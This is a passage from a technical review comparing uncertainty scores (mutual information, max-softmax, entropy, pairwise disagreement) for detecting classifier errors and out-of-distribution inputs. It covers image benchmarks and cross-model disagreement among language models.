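Mutual information did worse than the averaged top-class probability in 20 of the 23 tests of the convolutional networks, including all 12 with familiar or altered images. It did better in the other three, where the new-class images came from a completely different dataset. The better measure is the same under AUROC in all 23 tests, so the result does not depend on AURC's heavy penalty for confident errors.

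The values for CIFAR-100 with SVHN are high because about four-fifths of the images in that test are house numbers, which the classifier can't get right. With this mix, a perfect ranking would have an AURC of about 467 and a random one about 793. The 11-point advantage of mutual information is therefore modest and corresponds to an AUROC of 88.6% against 86.4%. A single network trained without dropout did slightly better still, with an AURC of 533.

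Comparing a dropout ensemble's mutual information only with a single network's max-softmax score can also overstate the benefit of epistemic uncertainty. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, mutual information had a better (lower) AURC, 88.2 against 93.0. But the ensemble also classified more images correctly, 75.0% against 72.8%, and its averaged top-class probability did better than either score. On AUROC, which measures only how well a score ranks errors, mutual information was worse than the single network's max-softmax score, 84.5% against 86.5%.

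Expected entropy beat mutual information in five of the six familiar tests and eight of the 11 new-class tests. Under the usual interpretation of the scores, expected entropy should work best on familiar images and mutual information on new classes. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that separating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty did not bring the expected benefits in their results. One possible reason is that a network often gives flat probabilities to an unfamiliar image on every dropout pass, as one would expect from Pearce and colleagues' argument, which raises expected entropy without creating disagreement between passes.

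With the vision transformer, the two scores performed almost equally well. Mutual information was worse than the averaged top-class probability in 17 tests, better in three and tied in three. The large gap on new iWildCam animals disappeared, and mutual information had a slightly better AURC, 161 against 163. On CIFAR-100 with SVHN, the order reversed, and mutual information had the worse AURC, 494 against 490.

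### How far the result goes

Jaeger and colleagues' main conclusion is that none of the methods they took from the literature beat the softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures. This baseline is the top-class probability from a single network or from the average of the dropout passes. It was best or close to best on familiar images and covariate shifts. Methods designed for OOD detection did best when the new classes came from a very different dataset, but they did much worse elsewhere. For example, the Mahalanobis distance improved the transformer's AURC from 52.7 to 48.8 when a classifier of house numbers received CIFAR-10 images, but worsened it from 86.1 to 188 on familiar iWildCam images.

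The conclusion is about performance across many conditions, and some methods had clear advantages in particular ones. ConfidNet, one of the trained confidence scores, improved the convolutional network's AURC from 10.1 to 5.0 on familiar CAMELYON slides but worsened it from 62 to 143 on iWildCam. An engineer building only a tumour classifier might reasonably choose ConfidNet after testing it on that task.

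The results are less informative about ensembles in general. Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge that their convolutional networks were small and not representative of the best available. Dropout was the only ensemble they tested. When Malinin and colleagues used 100 separately trained networks, mutual information was clearly the best measure for detecting unfamiliar images with CIFAR-100, so better ensembles might change the new-class results. They are less likely to change the results on familiar images, because mutual information was the worst measure for ranking errors in that study too.

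Dropout sometimes hurt the transformer's performance as well. On slides from other hospitals, training with dropout lowered its accuracy from 83.4% to 60.5% and raised its AURC from 62.5 to 304. A good ensemble should not make the classifier so much worse, so the transformer results are weak evidence of what a good ensemble could do.

Good ranking also doesn't guarantee a safe threshold. Jaeger and colleagues used ConfidNet on CIFAR-100 and chose a threshold to keep the error rate among accepted predictions below 15%. The threshold worked on familiar test images but let through too many errors as the corruptions became stronger. A threshold that a car maker sets in clear weather could fail the same way in fog, even if the score still ranks foggy images well.

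### Two explanations for conflicting results

ConfidNet is an extra network trained to predict the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. This probability would reveal many errors because it is low whenever the classifier favours a wrong class, but it can't be read off in use because the true class is unknown. The original ConfidNet paper reported that ConfidNet detected errors better than averaged dropout probabilities did on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Jaeger and colleagues reproduced this result with AUROC but reached the opposite conclusion with AURC.

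| | CIFAR-10, ConfidNet | CIFAR-10, dropout | CIFAR-100, ConfidNet | CIFAR-100, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.3% | 94.5% | 73.3% | 75.5% |
| AUROC | 94.2% | 94.1% | 88.9% | 87.5% |
| AURC × 1,000 | 5.32 | 5.23 | 72.7 | 67.0 |

The ConfidNet system makes about 267 errors per 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, and the dropout system about 245. ConfidNet ranks its errors better, but not by enough to make up for the extra ones. Dropout also does better on AUGRC, which Traub and colleagues proposed to correct AURC's weighting. Its AUGRC on CIFAR-100, calculated from the table's rounded figures, is 0.053, compared with 0.057 for ConfidNet. The two research groups' measurements are therefore compatible, although the groups answered different questions.

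The second explanation is rounding error in the softmax score. Computers usually store a network's outputs as 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits. If one logit leads the others by more than about 17, the top probability rounds to exactly 1. All predictions rounded this way get the same score, so the score can no longer separate the errors among them from the correct predictions.

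Vision transformers are often confident enough for this rounding to matter. On CIFAR-10, 82% of the transformer's top probabilities rounded to 1 at 32-bit precision. When Jaeger and colleagues used 64-bit numbers instead, its AUROC for error detection rose from 85.85% to 94.90% and its AURC fell from 3.48 to 0.95. Only 1.5% of the convolutional network's top probabilities rounded to 1, with no visible effect on its AUROC.

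Engineers can easily avoid this rounding error by converting the logits to 64-bit numbers before applying softmax, or by first dividing them all by a constant, which makes the probabilities less extreme. Jaeger and colleagues used 64-bit numbers for their main results, but they warn that the error could affect any study that ranks a transformer's predictions by max-softmax. Rounding should affect entropy less, because entropy also uses the small probabilities of the other classes, and 32-bit numbers can represent values near 0 much more finely than values near 1. A study could therefore find an advantage for entropy over max-softmax that comes only from rounding.

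### New classes without a change of style

FD-Shifts often takes its new-class images from another dataset, so they differ from the familiar images in style as well as content. Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to separate these two differences. They took new classes from the larger collection that supplied ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the photographs were collected in the same way. They removed classes that overlap with familiar ones, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream, and classes that people easily confuse with familiar ones, such as viola, which looks like violin. ImageNet-OOD has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

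The researchers tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives average AUROCs, in percent, for max-softmax and four OOD scores. Each column combines familiar ImageNet images with new-class images. The new-class images come from either ImageNet-OOD or OpenImage-O, which is older and has a different source. In the last column, misclassified familiar images count as positives along with the new-class images.

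| Score | New classes: OpenImage-O | New classes: ImageNet-OOD | Errors: ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-softmax | 84.6 | 79.8 | 86.9 |
| Largest logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 84.1 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 83.1 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 82.5 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 81.0 |

ASH-B, which modifies the network's internal features before computing a score, was 5.5 points better than max-softmax on OpenImage-O but slightly worse on ImageNet-OOD. None of the nine scores beat max-softmax by even one point on ImageNet-OOD. For detecting errors, max-softmax was best on ImageNet-OOD and in the other four comparisons Yang and colleagues ran.

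The largest logit shows how a score can get better at detecting new classes while getting worse at catching errors. It ranked the new-class images almost exactly as max-softmax did. Its small gain in new-class detection came from rating misclassified images of familiar classes as more familiar. This improves results on an OOD test, because those images do belong to trained classes, but it makes misclassifications harder to catch.

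Yang and colleagues also tested the scores on networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing, so a sound OOD score should do no better than guessing. Yet blurred images still tended to get scores typical of OOD data, and noisy images tended to get scores typical of in-distribution data, while results on ImageNet-OOD stayed close to guessing. Some apparent detection of unfamiliar content may therefore be a response to blur or noise.

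None of these scores uses an ensemble, so the experiment doesn't test mutual information directly. But it shows, with much larger images and more classes than CIFAR, that improving OOD detection can worsen error detection.

### Combining softmax with a second score

If softmax is better at detecting errors on familiar inputs and another score is better at detecting some new inputs, a system could use both. Xia and Bouganis (2022) designed such a combination in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*. They point out that a system has to reject both misclassified familiar images and images from new classes, so it may not matter if a score doesn't distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, as long as it separates both groups from correct predictions.

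Their method is called SIRC (Softmax Information Retaining Combination). With max-softmax as the main score, the doubt score is

doubt = (1 − p) × (1 + e^(−b(s − a)))

where p is the top probability and s is a second score that tends to be lower on new inputs. They set a to three standard deviations below the average of s on familiar data, and b to one divided by the standard deviation. For an image with an average s, the second factor is 1.05, so the doubt score is almost the same as with softmax alone. If s is five standard deviations below average, the factor is 8.4. A prediction with a top probability of 95% then gets a doubt score of 0.42, the same as a familiar-looking image with a top probability of 60%.

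The multiplication preserves the softmax ranking among familiar images, where the effect of s varies little. A weighted sum of the two scores would let s reorder familiar predictions, even though s is almost no help in identifying which of them are wrong. SIRC can do little about extreme overconfidence. If the top probability is 99.9999%, s would have to be nearly 14 standard deviations below average to raise the doubt score to 0.05.

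Xia and Bouganis tested SIRC with networks trained on 200 ImageNet classes. One version computed s from the part of the network's features that lies outside the main directions of variation in the training images. For one network design, this version raised the average AUROC over nine sets of new inputs from 91.0% to 92.6% and lowered the AUROC for familiar errors by less than 0.2 points. Energy, an OOD score computed from the logits, reached 92.1% on the new inputs, but its AUROC for familiar errors was 82.1%, compared with 90.4% for max-softmax.

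Nearly two-thirds of SIRC's average gain came from one set of artificial noise images, where the AUROC rose from 89.3% to 98.2%. On new classes that resemble the familiar ones, SIRC did not improve on max-softmax (85.5% against 85.6%). SIRC is therefore a low-compute safeguard against inputs that look very different, such as those from a broken camera, but it may not help with a new kind of vehicle that resembles known ones.

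How the scores are combined matters. A later attempt, *ShiftGuard*, fitted a logistic regression to max-softmax, entropy and the distance between an image's features and the average features of its predicted class. On familiar CIFAR-10 images, the combination detected errors with an AUROC of 88.1%, against 92.3% for max-softmax alone, which shows that adding scores can make error detection worse. In a test that set thresholds to guarantee an error rate below 5% on similar data, the combination accepted 80.6% of predictions, against 84.8% for entropy. The regression's training data contained only 76 errors, and the experiment used one trained network and no shifted images, so it doesn't show whether the distance would be worth including under shift.

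Mutual information could replace s in SIRC, with its sign reversed so that high disagreement gives a low value. This would test whether disagreement adds anything to softmax confidence, which is more useful to know than which of the two is better alone.

### Newer models and changing mixtures

It is less clear whether the results for mutual information hold for current models. Both scores gave nearly equal results with Jaeger and colleagues' transformer, but its dropout ensemble was often poor. A stronger test would be to train several large networks separately, then compare the two scores from that ensemble on familiar, altered and new inputs.

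Recent work has moved toward larger models. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) studies error detection with vision transformers of three sizes on ImageNet. Its test images include corruptions, artistic renditions, photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, and objects photographed in unusual settings. These are all covariate shifts, so they leave out one of the conditions in which mutual information might be expected to help. The main metric is AURC minus the lowest AURC possible at the classifier's accuracy. The paper uses it to compare transformers of different accuracy fairly, but Traub and colleagues cite evidence that it still depends on accuracy.

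Even a large benchmark has a fixed mix of conditions, and a deployed system will face a different mix. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) examines when the better of two scores stays better as the mix changes. A higher AUROC in every condition does not guarantee a higher overall AUROC, because the overall AUROC also compares errors in one condition with correct predictions in another.

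Suppose a classifier makes errors equally often in clear weather and in fog. Score P has an AUROC of 90% within each condition, but it rates every foggy image as more doubtful, so correct predictions in fog look as doubtful as errors in clear weather. Score Q has an AUROC of 85% within each condition and does not add doubt for fog. P is better if all the images are clear. With equal numbers of clear and foggy images, P's AUROC falls to about 82% while Q's stays at 85%. Under simple assumptions about how the scores are distributed, Q is better when fog makes up between about 21% and 79% of the images.

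The paper proves that more conditions allow much more complicated reversals. With a suitable pair of scores, the difference in AUROC can be proportional to any quadratic function with rational coefficients in the conditions' shares. Engineers choosing a score for a car would therefore need to compare the candidates across the mixes of weather and lighting the car might meet, including comparisons between conditions.

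## Errors made with high confidence

A confident error is a wrong prediction with a high top-class probability. Suppose the road classifier gives "clear" a probability of 99% while a person is standing in the lane. The max-softmax score ranks this among the safest predictions, and a threshold strict enough to catch it would also reject every correct prediction below 99%. A second network might give "person" 99% on the same image, and the disagreement would then reveal the problem. Such errors are the strongest argument for epistemic scores, because a single network's confidence can't reveal them.

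The argument is weaker against the ensemble's averaged top-class probability, which also reflects disagreement and is only 50% in this example. Mutual information can add information to that average when a minority of members disagree. Suppose that for one image, four of five members give "clear" 99% and the fifth gives it 1%. The average is 79% and the mutual information is 0.45 nats. If all five members give "clear" 79% for a second image, the average is the same but the mutual information is zero. Mutual information therefore ranks the first image as more doubtful, which helps if the ensemble misclassifies images like the first more often than images like the second.

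Mutual information also can't exceed predictive entropy, because expected entropy is never negative. With two classes and an average prediction of 99% for "clear", predictive entropy is 0.056 nats, so mutual information is at most a quarter of its value for input B. It reaches this maximum if 99 of 100 members are certain of "clear" and one is certain of "person". Disagreement is therefore most useful for detecting errors that one network makes confidently but the ensemble as a whole does not.

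### A pairwise measure of disagreement

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, proposed a measure without this ceiling. Mutual information compares each member with the average, as if the average were the truth. They object that the true probabilities may match one of the members instead, so they compare the members with one another:

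pairwise disagreement = (1/M²) Σₘ Σₙ Σₖ pₘ(k) ln [pₘ(k)/pₙ(k)]

The result is never smaller than mutual information. For input B, it is 0.53 nats, while mutual information is 0.22 nats. It becomes infinite if one member gives a class zero probability and another gives it a positive probability, but it is still zero whenever all members give the same probabilities.

Schweighofer and colleagues tested both measures on two collections of difficult photographs. ImageNet-A shows objects from familiar classes that a standard network misclassifies. ImageNet-O shows objects from new classes that a standard network labels with high confidence. They tested how well each measure separated each collection from ordinary ImageNet photographs, and how well it ranked the ensembles' own errors on the ordinary ones.

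They used four ensembles. Three of them share the body of one network, EfficientNetV2-S, and vary only its last layer. One applies dropout there, one has ten separately trained last layers, and one uses cSG-HMC, a method that collects many plausible settings of the weights by adding noise to training. The fourth ensemble consists of ten complete networks with different EfficientNet designs. The AUROCs, in percent, were:

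| Test | Ensemble | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | cSG-HMC | 67.7 | 78.5 | 79.2 |
| ImageNet-A | Dropout | 79.5 | 82.9 | 86.0 |
| ImageNet-A | Ten last layers | 81.9 | 69.4 | 81.3 |
| ImageNet-A | Ten networks | 88.7 | 89.0 | 88.0 |
| ImageNet-O | cSG-HMC | 60.9 | 67.5 | 68.9 |
| ImageNet-O | Dropout | 63.1 | 68.2 | 72.0 |
| ImageNet-O | Ten last layers | 60.0 | 56.1 | 60.5 |
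| ImageNet-O | Ten networks | 70.3 | 71.7 | 71.8 |
| Own errors | cSG-HMC | 70.0 | 75.8 | 76.7 |
| Own errors | Dropout | 86.7 | 79.1 | 83.1 |
| Own errors | Ten last layers | 91.0 | 66.1 | 82.4 |
| Own errors | Ten networks | 87.9 | 80.8 | 79.5 |

The first row is the best evidence for epistemic scores, since both measures of disagreement beat entropy by 11 points. But this lead is due more to entropy's poor result than to the quality of the disagreement measures. With the same network body, the entropy of the ten last layers reached 81.9%, higher than any score from cSG-HMC. With ten complete networks, mutual information led by only 0.3 points, barely more than the variation between test samples.

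On the ensembles' own errors, mutual information beat entropy only with cSG-HMC. With the other three ensembles, it was 7 to 25 points worse. For the ten complete networks, switching from entropy to mutual information would gain almost nothing on ImageNet-A and lose 7 points on ordinary errors. The comparison also leaves out the averaged top-class probability.

The ImageNet-A test counts every ImageNet-A photograph as a positive case and every ordinary photograph as a negative case, whether or not the ensemble labels them correctly, so it isn't strictly a test of errors either.

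### The construction of ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built both collections by discarding images that a standard network, ResNet-50, handled well. For ImageNet-A, they downloaded photographs of 200 familiar classes and ran two ResNet-50s on ten crops of each photograph. They removed a photograph if the networks classified any crop correctly, or if either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then limited each type of confusion, such as Persian cat with lynx, to 15 images, and graduate students chose clear photographs from the rest. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after the networks' predictions were checked, 1,452 after the limit on confusions, and 80 after the students' selection. ImageNet-A has 7,500 images in total, and the researchers estimate that people label about 90% of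 them correctly.

ImageNet-O contains 2,000 photographs of classes outside ImageNet's usual 1,000. Students picked them as clear examples from photographs that ResNet-50 had assigned to one of the 1,000 classes with high confidence. Because this selection used the max-softmax score, ResNet-50 was bound to do badly when the same score was used to detect the photographs. Its AUPR was 16.2%, slightly below the 16.7% expected from guessing.

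Such a filter can make a second score look better than it is. Suppose two scores each catch 80% of unfamiliar images and their misses are unrelated. If a researcher keeps only the images that the first score misses, the first catches none of them and the second still catches 80%. In practice, scores tend to miss many of the same images, which makes the effect smaller. Schweighofer and colleagues used EfficientNets, so the filter affected their scores only indirectly. But the selected images are also hard for other networks. In Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, a large vision transformer reached an AUPR of only 24.8% with max-softmax.

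The handicap on ImageNet-A works differently, because the filter did not require high confidence in the wrong class, though it did remove near misses. If a network gives a lynx 45% for "cat" and 40% for "lynx", the 15% rule excludes the photograph. The students then removed unclear photographs. The collection therefore contains few errors like those on input A, where all members are undecided between two classes and mutual information does not help. Ordinary errors include many of these, which may explain part of the difference between the ImageNet-A results and the error-detection results.

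The collections are still useful for testing a system on clear photographs that a standard network misclassifies, but they can't show which score would detect more errors in a normal stream of images.

### Disagreement between language models

Language models, which generate text, can repeat the same wrong answer each time someone asks. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested whether other models' answers expose such errors. Their scores use a measure of how similar two answers are in meaning, which is 1 for identical answers:

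aleatoric score = 1 − average similarity between answers from the same model

total score = 1 − average similarity between that model's answers and other models' answers

epistemic score = total score − aleatoric score

If a model always gives the same answer, its aleatoric score is 0. If that answer's average similarity to the other models' answers is 0.3, the total and epistemic scores are both 0.7.

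Hamidieh and colleagues tested five small open models from different developers on ten tasks, including trivia, translation and arithmetic. They pooled the answers and selected the 5% with the lowest aleatoric scores, where the models were most consistent. Within this group, wrong answers had significantly higher epistemic scores than right ones. This supports the central argument for epistemic scores, but an engineer can't tell from a difference between groups how many errors a given threshold would catch.

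The difference faded among answers with higher aleatoric scores, where Hamidieh and colleagues observe that both right and wrong answers become more uncertain. Another reason is that the formula limits the epistemic score. It subtracts the similarity between a model's answers and other models' answers from the similarity among the model's own answers, so if similarity can't be negative, the epistemic score can't exceed one minus the aleatoric score. When a model's own answers have an average similarity of only 0.4, the epistemic score can't exceed 0.4, however much other models disagree.

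Adding the two scores worked better than using either alone. With the same number of sampled answers, the total score had a higher average AUROC than the aleatoric score on every task. The gain was 15 points on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, the AUROC rose from 59% to 70% for GPT-4o and from 53% to 58% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two older commercial models. The total score also had the lowest (best) AURC on all ten tasks, while the epistemic score alone had a worse AURC than the aleatoric score on seven of them. On TriviaQA, the AURC was 0.254 for the aleatoric score, 0.343 for the epistemic score and 0.208 for the total score.

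As in the forest experiments, disagreement was most useful as part of a total score. The scores measure differences between texts, so the results don't compare mutual information with averaged top-class probability. One comparison did include scores based on word and sequence probabilities. For one model, Mistral-7B, the total score had an average AUROC of 72%, against 64% for the best alternative.

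Disagreement between models predicted errors best on tasks where the models tended to answer the same questions correctly. When models are right on different questions, those that are wrong often disagree with one that is right. Summarization poses a related problem, because two good summaries of the same article can differ. An ensemble used to predict errors needs models that agree when they are right and disagree when they are wrong, so diversity alone is not enough.

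### Entropy and truth

Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, argue that entropy can contain almost no information about whether an answer is true. Their first result limits how well any score can rank right and wrong answers:

|AUROC − ½| ≤ √(I / [2a(1 − a)])

Here a is the share of correct answers, and I is the mutual information between the score and correctness, not an ensemble's mutual information. If half the answers are correct and I is 0.01 nats, the AUROC can't exceed 64%.

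The second result shows that the value of I can be arbitrarily close to zero when the score is predictive entropy. In the proof, a model chooses between a correct and an incorrect answer that differ at one decisive point and otherwise continue routinely. For instance, a sentence with the wrong birthplace can be as predictable word by word as one with the right birthplace. The two answers then have the same entropy, so entropy can't distinguish them.

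The proof shows that such cases can occur, but not how often. In Srey and colleagues' experiments, entropy usually did much better than guessing. For three models on three sets of factual questions, eight of the nine AUROCs were between 69% and 87%. The exception was 34%, for Qwen-3-4B on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects. This is a different kind of failure, because an AUROC well below 50% means that the score contains information but ranks the answers the wrong way round. As a remedy, Srey and colleagues trained a small network on labelled answers to convert the score into a probability of being correct. This raised the AUROC to 63%, whereas reversing the score would have given 66%.

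The argument also applies to disagreement between models. If several models learned the same false birthplace from the same web pages, they would agree, and a disagreement score would be as uninformative as entropy. The first result covers any score with a continuous distribution, regardless of its source.

### Random-set networks

In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) developed another approach, random-set networks, which build epistemic uncertainty into a single network by scoring sets of classes as well as individual classes. The road classifier could put a weight of 0.6 on "clear", 0.1 on "person" and 0.3 on the set "clear or person". The last weight represents evidence that does not favour either class. The probability of "clear" then lies between 0.6 and 0.9, and the width of this range, 0.3, measures epistemic uncertainty. To make a prediction, the system divides each set's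 weight equally among its classes, which gives "clear" a probability of 0.75.

Manchingal illustrates the benefit with two ImageNet-A photographs that both networks misclassify. An ordinary ResNet-50 gives its wrong answers 86.9% and 95.0% confidence, while the random-set network gives its own 32.9% and 4.0%. Two images from a collection chosen because ResNet-50 misclassifies them don't show whether the random-set network also gives low confidence to its correct predictions. If it does, low confidence would be a poor warning of error.

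In separating ImageNet from ImageNet-O, the random-set network had an AUROC of 60.4%, which is still poor but better than the 54.3% of an ordinary network and the 55.4% of an ensemble of five. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, the AUROC was 94.9% for the random-set network, 93.1% for the ordinary network and 93.8% for the ensemble. The random-set network was also slightly more accurate than the others on both training datasets.

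The tests also provide little evidence about epistemic scores in particular. Manchingal divided the weight of each set among its classes, then ranked the images by the entropy of the resulting class probabilities, not by the width of the probability range. The comparison therefore supports a different way of training a network, scored by ordinary entropy. It also tests the detection of unfamiliar images, so it does not show how well the network ranks its own errors.

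### Mistakes that ensemble members share

Mutual information is zero when all members of an ensemble make the same mistake with the same probabilities, as they do on input C if it shows a person. How useful an ensemble is for catching confident errors therefore depends on how often its members make the same mistake.

Results on ImageNet-A suggest that separately trained image classifiers can fail on the same images. The collection consists of images that two ResNet-50 networks had misclassified. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch, and it classified only 2.2% of them correctly. Another ResNet-50 that first learned to recognise scenes, which might have given it different features, scored 1.6%. A larger ResNet reached 6.1% and a large vision transformer 28.2%. The transformer shared fewer of the failures, but its training also differed, so its design may not be the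 cause. These images were chosen because they are hard. The figures also count any wrong answer, including cases where two ensemble members would choose different wrong classes and their disagreement would still give a warning.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. It used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, with 71 models on HELM and 349 on Hugging Face. On HELM, such pairs gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On Hugging Face, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

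Models of different design shared fewer errors. Among models on Hugging Face, a common base architecture raised agreement on errors by 7.6 points and a common developer by 6.6 points, after allowing for other characteristics. These effects are small compared with the 30-point gap between actual and random agreement, so choosing models from different developers would remove only part of the excess agreement. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when their architectures and developers differed. Replacing an ensemble's members with more accurate ones could therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder to detect through disagreement.

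*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that raw agreement depends on the available answers and on how likely models in general are to choose the wrong ones. A question with one tempting wrong option will produce matching errors even between models with little in common. Matching errors lower a disagreement score whether they come from the question or from similarities between the models.

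Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The human figures come from earlier research, so the two ranges may not be directly comparable. Some correlation is also unavoidable if an error is the forecast minus the outcome, because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

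Shared errors hurt a majority vote more than they hurt a disagreement score. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. If both figures cover the same 15 models, at least one model disagreed with the vote and was right in about 90% of the cases where the vote was wrong. How well disagreement would separate wrong votes from right ones depends on how often the models also disagree when the vote is right.

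## Whether the epistemic estimates measure missing knowledge

Mutual information has usually ranked errors worse than the averaged top-class probability of the same ensemble. There are two possible explanations. Missing knowledge may cause fewer errors than the claim under test implies, so that even a perfect measure of it would rank errors poorly. Or disagreement among ensemble members may be a poor measure of missing knowledge, and a better one could still succeed. Error rankings alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers also need to test whether the estimate rises when a network has learned less and stays level when the labels are merely noisy.

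### How each method produces an estimate

In a deep ensemble, the training data constrain the networks' outputs mainly near the examples, so the networks may disagree elsewhere. But they usually share an architecture, training procedure and dataset, so they can also extrapolate in the same way. If every person in the training images is upright, five networks might all classify someone lying in the road as a shadow, and mutual information would be close to zero.

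Monte Carlo dropout makes all its passes through one trained network, so they share the same gaps in what it learned. How much the passes disagree also depends on the dropout rate, which an engineer chooses and which does not fall automatically as the network is trained on more data.

A Laplace approximation measures how sharply the training loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values. The method samples a weight from a narrow range if the loss rises steeply, because the data then determine the weight closely, and from a wide range if the loss is nearly flat. Doing this for every weight of a large network takes a lot of computation, so engineers often apply it only to the last layer. All the samples then use the same internal features. If those features are the same for a fallen tree as for an empty road, every sampled last layer gives the same output for both.

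Evidential networks have no members to disagree. Like the prior networks of Malinin and Gales, they output a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities, but they don't need examples of unfamiliar images. For each class, the network computes a non-negative number called evidence. With C classes:

β(k) = evidence for class k + 1

S = Σₖ β(k)

predicted probability of class k = β(k)/S

uncertainty = C/S

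With two classes and no evidence, each class gets 50% and the uncertainty is 1. Evidence of 8 for "clear" and 0 for "person" gives "clear" 90% and an uncertainty of 0.2. The evidence resembles a count of similar examples, but the original design doesn't base it on an actual count. The training labels give the right class but not the right amount of evidence, so an unfamiliar image that resembles a class can get a lot of evidence for it. A later design, the posterior network, calculates the evidence for each class by multiplying its number of training images by the estimated density of similar features in that class. This fails when an unfamiliar image has features that are common in the training images.

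Any ensemble's mutual information is also zero when all its members give even odds, even if they have no basis for doing so. *How disentangled are your classification uncertainties?* (de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro, 2024) illustrates this with two groups of points that overlap more towards the right. Knowledge was missing equally beyond the data on both sides, but mutual information was high only on the left. On the right, the networks predicted that the overlap continued where there were no points.

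### A benchmark on ImageNet

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested nineteen methods on thirteen tasks, some of which are different metrics for the same question. Twelve of the methods give a set or distribution of predictions, from which one can compute mutual information and expected entropy, and the other seven give a single score. On ImageNet, they took a ResNet-50 already trained on the dataset and trained it for another 50 epochs, leaving out one method because of memory and stability problems. On CIFAR-10, they trained larger-than-usual convolutional networks from scratch. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

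For each of the twelve methods, Mucsányi and colleagues compared how mutual information and expected entropy ranked the test images. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods. Distorting the ImageNet images to create more epistemic uncertainty lowered the correlations only slightly. The researchers conclude that the two scores hardly capture different kinds of uncertainty.

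Most methods detected errors on ImageNet with an AUROC within 0.014 of an ordinary single network's. This difference is small, particularly since the researchers computed up to fourteen scores for each of the twelve methods and used the best one. The evidential methods were the exception, with a clearly higher AUROC but lower accuracy. Results for selective prediction were similar, in that few methods beat the single network.

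The single network has a small disadvantage, but its confidence can still help detect errors on altered images. As the researchers distorted the ImageNet photographs more heavily, accuracy fell below 25%, but the AUROC for error detection stayed almost constant for nearly all methods. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell along with accuracy.

### Which scores did best

The best score was often not the one expected from theory. Mucsányi and colleagues tested epistemic uncertainty on distorted photographs, and expected entropy, supposedly the aleatoric score, almost always detected them better than mutual information, the epistemic one. The difference was large for a Gaussian process in the last layer, a method meant to become less certain away from the training data. With dropout, mutual information matched the other scores on mildly distorted images but did worse on severely distorted ones.

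The shallow ensemble, a single network with several output layers, did best of the twelve at this task when it used its best-performing score. When it used mutual information instead, it did only as well as an ordinary network. The epistemic scores predicted disagreement between human annotators surprisingly well, although that is meant to be an aleatoric task.

Distorted photographs are an imperfect test of missing knowledge because blur also makes an image more ambiguous, so some of the rise in expected entropy is correct. The test also leaves out new classes, the only condition in which mutual information did better in some of the FD-Shifts tests.

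The disagreement scores were among the worst at detecting the deep ensemble's errors. They did as well as the other scores for HET-XL, a network that predicts how much random variation to add to its own internal features. HET-XL learns this amount from the training labels, so disagreement between its samples may reflect ambiguity as much as missing knowledge. Mucsányi and colleagues recommend choosing a score by testing several. Hofman and colleagues cite that benchmark to support tailoring scores to tasks, but they derive the choice from the task's loss. Both approaches give reason not to use mutual information to detect the deep ensemble's errors.

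The results also raise doubts about relying on small images. Mucsányi and colleagues ranked combinations of method and score on both CIFAR and ImageNet, and the correlation between the two rankings was below 0.5 on nine of the thirteen tasks. It was 0.37 for detecting distorted images, only 0.08 for predicting human disagreement, and 0.52 for error detection measured by AUROC. Much of the evidence against mutual information comes from CIFAR images and might not have held on ImageNet, but for deep ensembles the larger dataset led to the same conclusion.

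### What a high correlation implies

Two scores that put all inputs in the same order have the same AUROC. If their orders are merely similar, the possible difference depends on the error rate. AUROC equals one half plus the difference between the average ranks of errors and correct predictions, divided by the number of predictions. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives, for large samples without ties,

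|difference in AUROC| ≤ √[(1 − r) / (6e(1 − e))]

where r is the rank correlation between the scores and e is the error rate. The ordinary network in the ImageNet benchmark was wrong 21.5% of the time. At that error rate, the AUROCs can differ by up to 10 points if r is 0.99 and by up to 47 points if r is 0.78.

The limit is even looser when errors are rare. For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 predictions are errors, and none of the errors is among the 100 most doubtful predictions. If a second score ranks every error 100 places higher and leaves the order otherwise unchanged, the rank correlation between the two scores is about 0.997, but the AUROC rises by 10.5 points. The correlation stays high because the 950 correct predictions move down by only about five places on average.

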